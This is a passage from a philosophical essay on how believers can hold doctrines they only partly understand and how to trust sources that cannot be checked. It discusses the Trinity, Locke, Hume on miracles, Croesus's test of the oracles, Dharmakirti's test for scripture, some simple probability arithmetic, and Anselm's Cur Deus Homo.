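Guillon's own solution starts from the word "daddy". A pupil can see that it contains three letters (D, A and Y) and also that it contains five. Anyone who does both counts can see that they are compatible, even though they sound contradictory. Philosophers then introduce the labels "type" and "token" for a difference that people have already noticed. Guillon thinks theologians introduced "substance" and "person" in a similar way. An uneducated believer may have experienced Jesus as Lord and as the Son of his Father, and be sure that there is only one God. She then already believes what the technical words express, without knowing that they express it.

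The comparison is only partly convincing. Someone who counts the letters twice can see how both answers are correct, but a woman can worship Jesus and reject polytheism without seeing how the two convictions fit together. Someone who thought that Father and Son were two names for one person might have much the same experiences. Guillon's account makes it plausible that ordinary believers believe more than they can express in theological terms, but it is less clear that they believe the official doctrine.

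### What Bob can and cannot infer

Guillon's second sign is easier to test than his first, because other people can observe which conclusions a person draws. Suppose Bob accepts his teacher's sentence, "The Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one", and tries to reason from it.

| Conclusion | Can Bob draw it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who says the sentence is false is mistaken. | Yes | He only needs to believe that the sentence is true. |
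| In some sense, the Father and the Son are not two. | Yes | "One" means at least this much on any reading. |
| The Father is the Son. | No | This would follow if "one" meant one person, but his teacher tells him that it does not. |
| The Father and the Son are two gods who always agree. | No | This would follow if "one" meant "of one mind", and his teacher rejects that too. |
| The Son is eternal, so the Father is eternal. | Not without asking | His teacher will say that the conclusion is true. |
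| The Son died on the cross, so the Father died on the cross. | Not without asking | His teacher will say that the conclusion is false. |

The last two rows show best what Bob lacks. Both arguments go from the Son to the Father in the same way, but Christians accept one conclusion and reject the other. Bob can memorise the two answers, but he cannot use them to work out a third case. By contrast, someone who understands "Anna and Ben are twins" can work out that they have the same mother and the same age without asking about each.

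A trained theologian does much better than Bob. She has a rule that whatever belongs to God's nature is true of all three Persons, while the death on the cross belongs to the human nature that only the Son took on. This rule lets her answer questions she has never been asked. She may still have no insight into how three Persons can be one God, so a person can become skilled at reasoning with a mystery while still finding it mysterious. Half-understood belief therefore comes in degrees. A person who hears "a Blictri exists" gets little beyond the first row of the table, so Toland's comparison is unfair to Bob and more so to the theologian.

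Bob could narrow the gap by asking more questions. Guillon similarly recommends that a philosopher puzzled by the creeds ask a competent authority whether a doctrine entails some sentence he already understands. Each answer improves his grasp, but however many he gets, he can't be sure that he has understood the whole meaning.

### "Without asking how"

For some Muslim theologians, accepting a statement about God included not drawing certain conclusions from it. The Qur'an mentions God's hands and face and describes him as seated on a throne, but it also says that nothing is like him. The Mu'tazilites, a school of theologians who gave reason a large role, took "hand" to mean power or favour. Others took it to mean a bodily limb. Abu al-Hasan al-Ash'ari, who left the Mu'tazilites in the early tenth century and founded the Ash'arite school, rejected both readings. He taught that believers should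 accept that God has hands because God says so, but should accept it *bila kayf*, "without asking how", and without likening God to his creatures.

Al-Ash'ari rejected the easier reading, that God's "hands" mean only his power. In the Quran, God asks Satan why he would not bow to Adam, whom God had created with his own two hands. Al-Ash'ari argued that the question would lose its point if "hands" meant only power, because God's power had made Satan as well.

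Under the formula, a believer may conclude that God honoured Adam in a special way, but not that God has fingers or takes up space. Toland would have asked what remains of a hand once all its ordinary features are gone. Something does seem to remain, since al-Ash'ari draws a conclusion about Adam from it, but people learn more from his argument about Adam than about what a divine hand is. Some later Ash'arites left the meaning of such passages to God, which is very close to Bob's "whatever this means". Others returned to figurative readings, which believers can understand but which may not be what God meant.

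### Words that guide conduct

Toland claimed that an idea nobody conceives can no more influence people's actions than a prayer in an unknown language can stir their devotion. The Irish philosopher George Berkeley denied this in *Alciphron* (1732), a dialogue whose title character is a freethinker who argues much as Toland did. Alciphron's example is grace, the divine help that Christians believe makes people good. He understands the word "grace" when it means beauty or favour, but when it means a power that works on the soul, he finds no idea in his mind. He argues that there can be no assent without an idea, and no faith without assent.

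Euphranor, who defends Christianity, begins with card games. Players use counters in place of money without thinking of a sum each time a counter changes hands. Words can likewise be useful without bringing an idea to mind every time. This first example gives him little support, because players can exchange their counters for coins at the end of the game, but nobody can exchange the words of a mystery for ideas.

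His second example, force, is much better. Alciphron shuts his eyes and tries to think of force apart from moving bodies and their effects, but he fails. Yet engineers reason about force successfully. Suppose one rope pulls a crate east with a force of 3 units and another pulls it north with a force of 4. If we draw the two pulls to scale as sides of a rectangle, its diagonal is √(3² + 4²) = 5 units long, and the crate moves as if a single rope pulled it along the diagonal with a force of 5. Anyone can learn and use this rule without having an idea of force in itself. Euphranor asks why people who accept force on these terms should reject grace.

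Berkeley then applies the point to the Trinity. A man may believe the doctrine on the authority of scripture, without distinct ideas of substance or personality, as long as belief in a Creator, Redeemer and Sanctifier produces "love, hope, gratitude, and obedience". Berkeley adds that freethinkers have the same kind of faith. Their fashionable followers believe that fate or chance governs the world. They could not say exactly what fate or chance is, but the belief makes them less afraid of what comes after death.

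Berkeley shows that people can use a word well without a mental picture to go with it, which is enough to refute the strict theory of meaning Alciphron relies on. But gratitude is a much looser guide than the engineer's rule. The rule gives a definite answer for every pair of ropes, and a different rule would give a different answer that somebody could test. A person who believed in three cooperating gods might love and obey them just as warmly, so devotion alone does not show which doctrine someone holds.

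Crito, another speaker in the dialogue, has a partial answer. He says the creeds' disputed terms were mainly meant to convey "a negative sense". They ruled out both polytheism and Sabellianism, the view that Father, Son and Spirit are one person in different roles. A believer who knows what the terms exclude partly understands them, just as Bob does when he learns that "one" does not mean one person.

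Berkeley's most practical example is a greedy man who could seize a fortune by a secret breach of trust. Berkeley argues that talk about the beauty of virtue will not stop him, but a sincere belief in a future life will, even though that life is a mystery. This is psychologically plausible. But the man holds back because he expects to be happy or miserable after death, and he knows what happiness and misery are, so he is acting on the part of the mystery that he understands.

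### How believers use what they profess

If Sperber is right, a person might affirm a doctrine when asked about it and then reason as if it were false. The psychologists Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, looked for this in university students. They asked the students what they believed about God and gave them three tasks that involved following and remembering short stories. In one story, a boy whose leg is trapped in a river begins to pray while God is answering another prayer elsewhere, and God soon moves a rock and frees him. A God who can attend to everything at once would not need to finish answering one prayer before turning to the next. But students who professed belief in an unlimited God often remembered the stories as if God had human limits, without noticing that they had changed anything. The size of the effect changed when the researchers made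 the students more aware of their own theology.

That last result suggests that the students had not merely memorised the doctrine, since calling it to mind affected how they understood a story. Without a reminder, they fell back on what they knew about people. Peter Westh (2006) disputes this interpretation in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts*, arguing that the data do not support the conclusions researchers have drawn from them. The 2011 version is subtitled *The role of narrative*, and stories do offer another explanation. They relate one event after another, so someone who reads about two prayers in sequence may remember God answering them in sequence, whatever they believe about God.

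People also do not treat God as human in every way. In the first of three studies in *Attributes of God* (2016), participants attributed psychological properties to God significantly more often than bodily ones. Christian doctrine describes God as knowing and willing, so some answers that make God sound human agree with doctrine.

A later experiment used single statements about God instead of stories, and measured how quickly and accurately participants judged them. The Psychonomic Society's *God is human-like* reports that the idea of a human-like God persisted even in people with more than eighty years of Christian belief. Three participants had master's degrees in theology and had taught religion. All three were slower when doctrine and the human-like idea implied different answers, and two of them also made more mistakes. Still, slowness is weak evidence of poor understanding. People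 are slow to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" is printed in blue, though they know the ink is blue.

Surveys give a more direct measure, because they show whether people accept the consequences of a doctrine that they affirm. For Lifeway Research's *The State of Theology* (2025), researchers questioned 3,001 Americans from 6 to 15 January 2025. They included 637 evangelicals, according to WORLD's *U.S. evangelicals confused on gospel truths, Ligonier finds* (2025). The results for three statements were as follows:

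| Statement | Americans who agreed | Evangelicals who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| There is one true God in three persons: Father, Son and Holy Spirit. | 71% | 97% |
| The Holy Spirit is a force but not a personal being. | 57% | 53% |
| Jesus was a great teacher, but he was not God. | 49% | 28% |

If 97% of evangelicals affirm the Trinity and 53% call the Spirit a force, at least 50% must do both, because the figures add up to 150%. By the same arithmetic, at least 25% of evangelicals affirm the Trinity and agree that Jesus was not God. Among Americans as a whole, at least 28% affirm the Trinity and call the Spirit a force.

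Some of these people may have misread the questions. "Jesus was a great teacher, but he was not God" makes two claims, and a hurried Christian could agree because of the first. "Personal being" may suggest a being with a body. But many of the answers were firm. Bowman reports in *The State of Theology Survey and Trouble with the Trinity* that 31% of evangelical church members strongly agreed that the Spirit is a force and 22% strongly agreed that Jesus was not God. Lifeway Research suggests another explanation, that contradictions may not trouble people who do not think religion has right and wrong answers. In the same survey, 46% of Americans agreed that religious belief is not about objective truth.

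The answers about the Spirit are the most telling, because nobody needs a theory of the Trinity to get from "three persons" to "the Holy Spirit is a person". The first statement names the Spirit as one of the three. At least half of the evangelicals affirmed that statement and then denied, at least in words, that the Spirit is a person. Christianity Today's *Survey* (2025) reports that Ligonier Ministries, which sponsored the research, blamed either the churches for not teaching sound doctrine or churchgoers for not listening. Better teaching could correct this mistake, since anyone can learn the sentence "the Holy Spirit is a person". But pupils who learned only that sentence would still be in Bob's position, and would have to ask their teacher about the next one.

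## How can a source be trusted when its statements cannot be checked?

If Bob has to ask his teacher about every new statement, he needs some reason to think that his teacher is right. Aquinas raises this problem in the question on faith at New Advent, where an objector argues that it is dangerous to assent to something one cannot judge to be true or false. People normally judge a statement by tracing it back to principles they already know, and they cannot do this with a matter of faith.

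Aquinas appeals partly to miracles, which believers can examine. He also says that believers feel an inward prompting from God, which he seems to rate above the miracles. He compares the light of faith to virtue, which guides a good person's judgement. An honest trader, for example, can usually tell that a deal is crooked without consulting a book on ethics.

Aquinas's appeal to an inner light is circular if he means it as an argument. A believer should accept the doctrine because God's light inclines her to it, and she knows from the doctrine that the light is God's. But Aquinas may only be describing how believers come to judge correctly. People similarly rely on memory without first proving that it is reliable, and any proof would require them to remember its earlier steps. Aquinas himself compares the inner light to the natural light by which everyone accepts first principles.

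On this reading, a believer whose light really comes from God is in no danger, but nobody can yet distinguish her from someone who merely feels certain. Others can check the honest trader's judgement by asking his customers how his deals turned out. Nearly everyone also agrees about first principles, whereas people with equally strong religious convictions contradict one another.

### Locke's rule

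According to Boespflug and Pasnau's *Locke on Enthusiasm*, Locke pressed this point in a chapter on "enthusiasm" that he added to the fourth edition of his *Essay* in 1700. Enthusiasts believed that God spoke to them directly and that they didn't need to examine what they heard. Locke argued that if they can see that a statement is true, from its own evidence or from a proof, they know it as anyone else could and don't need a revelation. If they accept it because God revealed it, they need some way of knowing that he did. Locke thought they could offer only the strength of their conviction as evidence of this, and St Paul had been just as convinced when he was persecuting Christians.

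Locke noted that the prophets had asked for further proof of their revelations. Moses heard a voice from a bush that burned without being consumed, but he did not think this was reason enough to go to Pharaoh until God also turned his rod into a serpent. Gideon asked for a sign even though an angel had given him his orders. Aquinas is not an enthusiast in Locke's sense, because he also appeals to miracles, but he and Locke rank the evidence differently. Locke allowed that God may enlighten people privately, but thought they could safely trust the experience only if it agreed with reason or scripture.

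Locke held that "Reason must be our last judge and guide in everything", including where a supposed revelation came from and what it means. He did not doubt God's own word, so his only doubt was about how a statement had reached the believer.

Revelation reaches most believers by a long route. Locke observes that someone who reads about the flood cannot be as sure of it as Noah, who saw it, or as sure that Moses wrote the book as someone who watched him write it. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that God spoke to a prophet, 90% sure that, if so, the text preserves the message, and 90% sure that, if it does, she understands the words. She should be only about 73% sure (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729) that she has God's message, even if she has no doubt about God's honesty. By Locke's standard, any confidence beyond what her evidence supports comes from something other than the love of truth. Aquinas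 attributes that extra confidence to the will and to grace.

### Miracles as credentials

Locke and Aquinas both counted miracles as evidence that God had spoken, but few believers claim to have seen one, and the rest depend on witnesses. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), argued that people trust witnesses only because experience shows that witnesses usually tell the truth. But experience also shows that dead people do not come back to life, so anyone who hears a report of a resurrection has to weigh one body of experience against the other. Hume concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened. According to Internet Infidels, he allowed that testimony might establish some breaches in the usual course of nature. But he denied that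 it could ever prove a miracle well enough to be "the foundation of a system of religion".

In *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, the philosopher Peter Millican (2024) uses a medical example to show what Hume got right. In the example, one person in a million has a genetic condition, and a test for it is right 99.9% of the time. If a billion people take the test, 999 of the 1,000 who have the condition will test positive, but so will 999,999 of those who don't. Only about one positive result in 1,002 is correct. Hume's opponent Richard Price had argued that if a witness is right nine times out of ten, anything he reports is 90% likely to be true, however improbable it would otherwise be. The example refutes this, because the test is right 99.9% of the time and yet almost all its positive results are wrong.

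Hume's rule fails for lotteries. Suppose a newspaper reports that ticket 297 won a draw of 1,000 tickets, and that its clerk writes down a random wrong number one time in 100. A mistake by the clerk is more likely than a win for ticket 297, so Hume's rule implies that readers should not believe the report. But the report is 99% likely to be correct, because a clerk who made a mistake could have written any of 999 wrong numbers and would rarely have written 297.

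Reports of miracles seem closer to the medical test. When people invent or exaggerate, they don't choose at random from everything that might have happened. Hume says they enjoy wonders, like to be first with the news, and may lie for a cause they consider holy, so false reports tend to describe the same sorts of events as true ones. He was right that a miracle needs far better testimony than an ordinary event.

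Hume was wrong if he meant that no amount of testimony could be enough. *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* quotes the philosopher of science John Earman, who dismissed Hume's principles as "vapid, specious, or at variance with actual scientific practice". In the medical example, after two positive results from independent tests, the patient has about an even chance of having the condition, and a third raises the chance to 99.9%. But this works only if the errors are independent, which is hard to establish for ancient witnesses who may have heard the story from one another.

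Even a well-attested miracle would not show who caused it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how anyone could tell an act of God from a spontaneous lapse in the natural order, and Locke pointed out that other spirits might put ideas into people's minds. According to *Hume and Catholic Miracles*, John Calvin needed to dismiss the miracles his Catholic opponents cited, so he called them delusions of Satan because they led people away from the true worship of God. He regarded the Bible's own miracles as beyond criticism.

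Calvin's position is consistent if the biblical miracles established the doctrine first and he then used the doctrine to judge later claims. But a person who started from another religion's miracles could dismiss the Bible's in the same way. To choose between the two religions, an inquirer needs evidence that does not depend on already accepting either one's doctrine.

### Croesus tests the oracles

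People can sometimes test a source by asking it something they already know. The Greek historian Herodotus tells how Croesus, king of Lydia in the sixth century BC, tested seven oracles before going to war with Persia. In the translation at Classical Wisdom, Croesus sent messengers to ask the oracles, on the hundredth day from their departure, what he was doing. On that day he boiled a tortoise and a lamb together in a bronze cauldron. The priestess at Delphi replied that she could smell a tortoise boiling in bronze with the flesh of a lamb. Croesus decided that Delphi had a true oracle. He also came to trust the oracle of Amphiaraus, though Herodotus could find no record of its answer.

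Croesus's test of knowledge was well designed because he chose something nobody was likely to guess, kept it secret and asked several sources the same question. If the story is true, Delphi probably didn't succeed by luck, though a spy in the royal kitchen could have supplied the answer.

Croesus then sent Delphi a huge amount of gold and asked whether he should march against the Persians. Both oracles replied that if he did, he would destroy a great empire, and they advised him to find allies among the strongest of the Greeks. He was delighted and asked Delphi how long his monarchy would last. The priestess told him to flee when a mule became king of the Medes. Croesus assumed that no mule ever would, so he marched and lost his kingdom.

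When Croesus complained, the priestess defended the oracle. According to Herodotus (*Histories*, 1.91, Perseids translation), she said that Croesus "is wrong to complain" and that he should have asked whether the god meant his own empire or that of the Persian king, Cyrus. The mule in the prophecy was Cyrus, whose mother was a Median princess and whose father was a Persian of lower rank. She also said that Apollo had delayed the fall of Croesus's capital by three years, which Croesus could not check. He accepted that the fault was his.

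Croesus had tested only half of what Locke's rule requires. He had evidence that Delphi knew things, but none that he would understand what Delphi told him. His test question had a plain answer that he could compare with what he had done. The reply about the war would have come true whichever empire fell, so it gave him almost no information about who would win. The priestess was right that he should have asked again. A better test would also have included questions about the future whose answers could prove plainly wrong.

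### Dharmakirti's test for scripture

Around 600 CE, the Indian Buddhist philosopher Dharmakirti worked out a more systematic test. *Beyond Reasonable Doubt?* (Eltschinger, 2020) explains that Dharmakirti recognised only two reliable sources of knowledge, perception and inference. People can see a table, and they can infer a fire on a distant hill from its smoke. But they cannot use either method to learn exactly which actions lead to which results in a later life. Dharmakirti called such matters radically inaccessible and held that ordinary people who want to act on them have to rely on scripture. He gave scripture no authority on anything people can settle by perception or inference.

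India had many scriptures, and they disagreed. Dharmakirti, who credited the method to his predecessor Dignaga, proposed that a person should trust a scripture on inaccessible matters only if it passes three checks:

1. Nothing in it conflicts with perception.
2. Nothing in it conflicts with inference from facts.
3. It does not contradict itself.

His example of the third check concerns ritual bathing. If a scripture teaches that demerit consists of desires and the actions that come from them, it cannot consistently prescribe washing to remove demerit, because water does not remove desires. Dharmakirti used this kind of argument against the Vedas, and Eltschinger notes that in practice he applied the method only to other people's scriptures. Dharmakirti also offered a shorter test, checking only a scripture's central teachings. For Buddhists these are the four noble truths, about suffering,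 its cause, its end and the way to end it.

According to *Can human beings receive knowledge from non-human sources?*, the Mimamsa school defended the Vedas by arguing that any author can make mistakes, so only a text that nobody composed is free from error. Buddhists replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that nobody could understand such a text, because there would be no speaker who meant one thing by its words rather than another.

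The Wisdom Experience's *Scripture, Logic, Language* describes Dharmakirti's method as essentially an inductive argument that a scripture which is right about what people can check is probably right about what they can't. Dharmakirti conceded that this inference is flawed, because people who are reliable on one subject make mistakes on another. He compared it to tasting one fruit and concluding that others of the same colour taste the same, or to finding some grains of rice cooked and concluding that the whole pot is. When an opponent argued that the whole Veda must be true because it correctly says that fire is a remedy for cold, Dharmakirti replied that a reader should check every statement that can be checked, and that even then the result remains doubtful.

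He recommended the test anyway, because people who need guidance on inaccessible matters have nothing better. Farmers likewise sow without knowing whether drought will ruin the crop. His commentator Shakyabuddhi argued that it would be irrational to act only on certainty. The comparison with farming has a weakness, because farmers see each year's harvest and can learn which seeds to avoid, but people cannot learn from anyone's later life which scripture was correct.

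Dharmakirti's rice example is also stronger than his fruit example. The rice grains have been in the same water for the same time, so one cooked grain is good evidence about the rest. Two fruits of the same colour may come from different trees, so one is weaker evidence about the other. Similarly, a scripture's checkable statements reveal more about its other statements if they have a common origin. If a sage learned about nature by looking and about karma by a special kind of vision, his being right about nature shows little about whether he is right about karma.

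### How far a good record carries

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose a source has answered 50 checkable yes/no questions and got all of them right. Before the test, the questioner had no idea how reliable the source was, so she treated every reliability *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. A source with reliability *p* gets 50 out of 50 with probability *p*⁵⁰, so high values of *p* now count for much more than low ones. Her new estimate is the average of *p* with these weights:

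∫*p*⁵¹ d*p* ÷ ∫*p*⁵⁰ d*p* = (1/52) ÷ (1/51) = 51/52 ≈ 0.98,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The estimate stays below 1 because a source that is wrong one time in 100, for example, would quite often get 50 questions right in a row.

This figure applies to more questions of the same kind. Now suppose the questioner thinks there is a 60% chance that the source is equally reliable on questions nobody can check, and that otherwise its answers there are no better than a coin toss. Her confidence in its next uncheckable answer should be

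0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 0.79.

More testing of the same sort would hardly raise her confidence. If the source got 500 out of 500, her confidence would rise only to 0.80, and further tests could never raise it above that, because the remaining doubt is about whether the record carries over to statements she cannot check. A change in the chance that it carries over would affect her confidence much more.

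| Chance that the record carries over | Confidence in the next uncheckable answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.64 |
| 60% | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.93 |
| 100% | 0.98 |

She would not need this estimate if the source supplied a proof that a computer could check line by line, because she could then test the answer itself.

Several things could reasonably raise the 60%. One is evidence that the source reaches its checkable and uncheckable answers in the same way. Another is an answer that nobody could check when the source gave it but that was later confirmed, such as a clear prediction that came true. A third is agreement between sources. If two independent sources each deserve a confidence of 0.79 and give the same answer, confidence in that answer rises to about 0.93. If they contradict each other, it falls to 0.50, which is the problem with rival revelations. Delphi and Amphiaraus gave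 Croesus the same answer about the great empire, but he had no evidence that their priests had reached it independently.

We should trust a source less if it has a motive to mislead. Dharmakirti trusted a teacher who is right about the four noble truths partly because nobody makes false statements without a purpose. That reason is only as good as the evidence that the teacher has no such purpose. Delphi grew rich from Croesus's gifts, and its priests had an interest in giving replies that would please him and that they could defend afterwards.

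The most difficult case is a source that is honest only when someone could catch it lying. Hume thought that people trust witnesses partly because witnesses feel shame at being caught in a falsehood, but that shame offers no protection when nobody can expose them. He described Alexander, a second-century false prophet who began his career in Paphlagonia, where Lucian considered the people ignorant. Hume thought the philosophers of Athens would have exposed Alexander at once if he had started there. Instead, his reputation grew until the emperor Marcus Aurelius relied on his prophecies for a military campaign.

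A source of this kind would answer all 50 checkable questions correctly, just as an accurate and wholly honest source would, so the test gives no evidence about which of the two it is. If the questioner began with a 60% chance that the source was honest throughout, she should still put it at 60% after 50 correct answers, or after 5,000. She may also have been too generous in assuming that, in the other 40% of cases, an uncheckable answer would be right half the time. A source that always lied when it could not be checked would get every such answer wrong, and her confidence in one of these answers would then be only 0.6 × 0.98, or about 0.59.

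She can learn more by checking answers that the source believes she cannot check. For example, she might secretly keep a copy of a sealed letter and ask ten yes/no questions about it. A source that tosses a coin whenever it thinks it cannot be checked has one chance in 1,024 of getting all ten right. An honest source with a record of 50 out of 50 has about an 84% chance. If all ten answers are correct, the chance that the source is honest throughout rises from 60% to more than 99.9%, which even thousands of open checks could not achieve. Croesus hid the answer to his question but not the fact that it was a test, because his messengers would have had no other reason to cross the sea and ask what their own king was doing.

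Hidden checks are impossible for mysteries, because everyone knows that no human being can verify a statement about God's inner life. A source that lied only when it was sure not to be caught could pass the test of the letter and still lie about the Trinity. Dharmakirti's third check, looking for contradictions, does apply to such doctrines, but a careful liar can be consistent, particularly about something vague. The believer's best reply is that God has no motive to deceive and could not do so. If that is true, it removes the doubt about God, but not about the people who say they are passing on his words.

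Someone whose confidence in an answer is 0.79 may still have good reason to act on it. The odds that the answer is right are about 3.7 to one, so acting makes sense if the loss from a wrong answer would be less than about 3.7 times the gain from a right one. A farmer who risks a sack of seed for a harvest is well within that limit. Croesus, who risked his kingdom and his freedom to stop a neighbour from growing stronger, was probably outside it, even if Delphi had told him plainly that he would win.

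## What is left for the mind to do once the answer is given?

People who trust a source on something they cannot check may stop once they have its answer, or they may try to find out why the answer is true. Augustine urged Christians to try. He held that understanding grows out of belief, and he liked to quote a verse of Isaiah that read, in his Latin Bible, "Unless you believe, you will not understand". The Hebrew is closer to "you will not stand firm", a sense Augustine also knew from another translation. He thought readers could learn from both. Aquinas still used the verse eight centuries later, in a passage that Davies (2014) quotes in *Aquinas on Teaching and Learning*.

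In one sermon Augustine imagined an opponent who wanted to understand before believing, and conceded that the man was partly right. Augustine held that hearers must understand a preacher's words before they can believe anything, but that they can understand what God's word is about only once they believe it. His programme therefore starts from the position of Sperber's pupil Bob, who accepts a sentence he hardly grasps.

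Anselm's *Proslogium* (1077–1078) was first titled *Faith Seeking Understanding*. In it he speaks to God as someone trying to understand what he already believes. He hopes to understand to some degree a truth that he loves, but not to comprehend God fully. He says belief has to come first because, although God made the human mind in his own image, vice has worn that image away, and the mind cannot do its proper work until God renews it.

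The book's argument for God's existence runs as follows:

1. Believers hold that God is a being than which nothing greater can be conceived.
2. Even a fool who denies God understands these words, so such a being exists at least in his mind.
3. To exist in reality as well is greater than to exist in the mind alone.
4. If this being existed in the mind alone, people could conceive of something greater, which contradicts the first step.
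5. It therefore exists in reality.

A monk named Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island, and most later philosophers have agreed that something is wrong with Anselm's argument. Anselm was satisfied with it, and he thanked God for letting him understand God's existence so well that he could not fail to understand it even if he were unwilling to believe.

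If that were right, he would no longer need to trust anyone on this point. But a fool who had never believed could follow the same five steps, so it is hard to see why belief had to come first. Perhaps it only helped him keep looking. Anselm reports that he nearly gave up the search as hopeless, and people look longer for a proof when they are sure there is something to prove. Mathematicians are often convinced of a theorem years before they can prove it.

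### Why God became a man

Anselm's *Cur Deus Homo* ("Why God Became Man") takes up a doctrine that seems much harder to reach by reason. He began the book in England and finished it in 1098, in exile in southern Italy. It is a dialogue with a monk named Boso, who says that his own faith would stand even if he understood none of it, but that it would be neglect not to try. Boso also asks, on behalf of unbelievers, why God, who created the universe with a word, should have to be born, suffer and die to forgive people. They object that nobody would call a man wise if he did by hard labour what he could have done easily.

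Anselm first answers with symmetries. Death came through a man's disobedience, so it was fitting for life to return through a man's obedience. Sin began with a woman, so the saviour should have a human mother. The devil defeated a man by means of a tree, and a man defeated the devil by suffering on one. Boso finds this beautiful but insufficient. He says a painter needs a solid surface, and offering such pictures to people who think the story is fiction is like painting on a cloud. He wants Anselm to show the necessity first and add the pictures afterwards.

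Boso also rejects an explanation that many Christians had accepted, that the devil had acquired a right over human beings which God had to overcome fairly. He argues that the devil and humanity both belong to God, and that a servant who persuades another servant to run away gains no claim that their master must respect. He still believes that Christ rescued people from the devil, and rejects only this explanation of why God did it that way.

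Anselm's main argument, which takes up most of the two books, has seven steps:

1. People owe God complete obedience. When they sin they withhold it, and so they run up a debt.
2. God cannot simply cancel the debt, because he would then be treating the guilty and the innocent alike. Either he punishes sinners or someone makes satisfaction, a payment that makes up for the wrong.
3. If God punished everyone, he would fail in his purpose of giving human beings eternal happiness, and God does not fail.
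4. Someone must therefore make satisfaction, and the payment must be worth more than everything that exists apart from God.
5. Only God can give something worth that much.
6. Only a human being ought to pay, because human beings owe the debt.
7. The one who pays must therefore be both God and human.

A sinner cannot clear the debt by behaving well from now on, because he owes good behaviour anyway. A tenant who breaks a window does not pay for the glass by paying next month's rent on time. The size of the payment in the fourth step comes from another exchange, in which Anselm asks Boso whether he would take a single glance against God's will to save the whole universe from destruction. Boso admits he should not. If disobeying God with even a glance is worse than losing the universe, then nothing in the universe is valuable enough to make up for it.

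The last three steps, which come in the second book of *Cur Deus Homo*, work by elimination.

| Who might pay | Able to pay enough? | Owes the debt? |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary human being | No | Yes |
| An angel | No | No |
| God, without becoming human | Yes | No |
| One person who is both God and human | Yes | Yes |

Anselm also excludes the angel because people would owe service to whoever rescued them from eternal death. An angel's rescue would make them servants of a creature, when they should serve only God. The God-man can make amends for sin because he can give something he does not already owe. Death is the penalty for sin, so a sinless man need not die, and if he freely gives up his life, he gives more than God requires.

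Near the end of *Cur Deus Homo*, Anselm tells Boso that they have found God's compassion, which had seemed to disappear when they considered God's holiness and human sin. If the premises are true, Boso has gained understanding. He began with a doctrine that made God look either weak or needlessly harsh. He can now explain how mercy and justice fit together in it and answer new questions, such as whether two angels could have done what one could not. Bob, who has only his teacher's sentence, can do neither.

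Anselm made large claims for the argument. In his preface he promises to leave Christ out of view, as if nobody had ever heard of him, and to prove that nobody can be saved without Christ. In the translation that Miller uses in *Giving the Devil his Due*, Anselm offers "necessary reasons". But he also asks Boso to treat anything he says that higher authority does not confirm as only how the matter appears to him for now. He adds that deeper reasons will remain hidden whatever anyone says. He seems to have thought his reasoning was conclusive as far as it went, but that he might still have reasoned badly.

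The second step is the weakest. Boso had already pointed out that God's anger is only his will to punish, so God could presumably decide not to. In the last part of his *Summa*, Aquinas agrees that God could have forgiven sin without demanding anything in return. A judge who lets a thief off wrongs the victim, but someone who overlooks an offence against himself is merciful and wrongs nobody. God has no superior whose rights he must protect. Aquinas therefore distinguishes two ways in which a thing can be necessary. Food is necessary because nobody can live without it, whereas a horse is necessary for a journey only in the sense that the traveller gets there better with one. He thinks God's becoming man was necessary only in the second sense.

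That seems the better view, even for a reader who accepts everything else Anselm says about sin. It also explains how a skilled reasoner could overrate his own proof. Anselm could easily leave Christ out of his premises, but he could not help thinking of Christ while he chose them. He knew which conclusion he had to reach, and anyone in that position can keep adjusting the premises until the conclusion follows.

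### Epicycles and reasons of fittingness

A reason of fittingness shows how an accepted truth makes sense without proving it. Aquinas explained how such reasons work in his reply to Richard of St Victor on the Trinity. He did not mention Anselm there, but his explanation also covers Anselm's symmetries, and the main argument once its second step is dropped. People may use reason to prove a principle, as Aquinas thought astronomers could prove that the heavens move at a constant speed. They may also start from an accepted principle and show that its results agree with what they see, as astronomers did with eccentrics and epicycles.

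A small calculation shows how right he was that another theory might fit just as well. Put the Earth at the centre of a grid. An eccentric is a circle whose centre is not the Earth. If a planet travels round an eccentric circle of radius 10 whose centre lies 1 unit to the right of the Earth, then at angle θ its position is

(1 + 10 cos θ, 10 sin θ).

An epicycle is a small circle that rides on a larger one. Suppose that a point travels round a circle of radius 10 centred on the Earth, and that the planet rides on an epicycle of radius 1 which turns so as to keep it always 1 unit to the right of that point. At angle θ its position is

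(10 cos θ + 1, 10 sin θ).

The two positions are identical at every angle, so no one could decide between the two theories by observing the planet's movement. Ptolemy knew this. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler used neither device and accounted for the planets' movements with ellipses.

A good fit is evidence for a doctrine only if people would have been less likely to find one had the doctrine been false. Anselm's symmetries do badly on this test. Boso suggests that God could have made a new sinless man as he made Adam, with no human parents. If Christians had believed that God did this, some theologian would surely have found it fitting for the second Adam to begin life as the first did. The elimination argument does better because it rules out an angel and an ordinary human being, so it would have counted against a doctrine that put either in Christ's place.

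Reasons of fittingness have a use besides serving as evidence. A student of astronomy who learned the epicycle theory could predict where Mars would be next spring, and could see how its occasional backward movement followed from the same circles as its ordinary course. She could have learned neither from a list of positions alone. Aquinas thought that good reasons of fittingness help a believer in a similar way. She already accepts the doctrine on God's authority, and the reasons show her how its parts fit together.

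### The student who leaves empty

Aquinas thought that teachers owed their students such reasons. At certain times of year, a master at Paris held a quodlibet, a public debate in which the audience could ask about anything. At one of these, someone asked whether a master should settle theological questions by authority or by reason. Aquinas replied that it depends on the purpose of the debate. If the purpose is to remove doubt about whether something is true, the master should cite authorities whom his opponents accept. But if it is to help students understand a truth they believe, he must look for reasons that reach its root and show how it is true. If he relies on authority alone, the student will be certain that the thing is so but won't understand it, and "would depart empty" (translated by McPike, 2019, in *Aquinas on the use of reason vs. authority*).

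The passage is often hard to find because writers number it differently. It is the third article of question 9 in the fourth quodlibet. Johnson uses this numbering in *Therese Bonin posts English translation of Quodlibet IV.9.3*, as does a paraphrase headed *Quotation*, but McPike swaps the quodlibet and question numbers.

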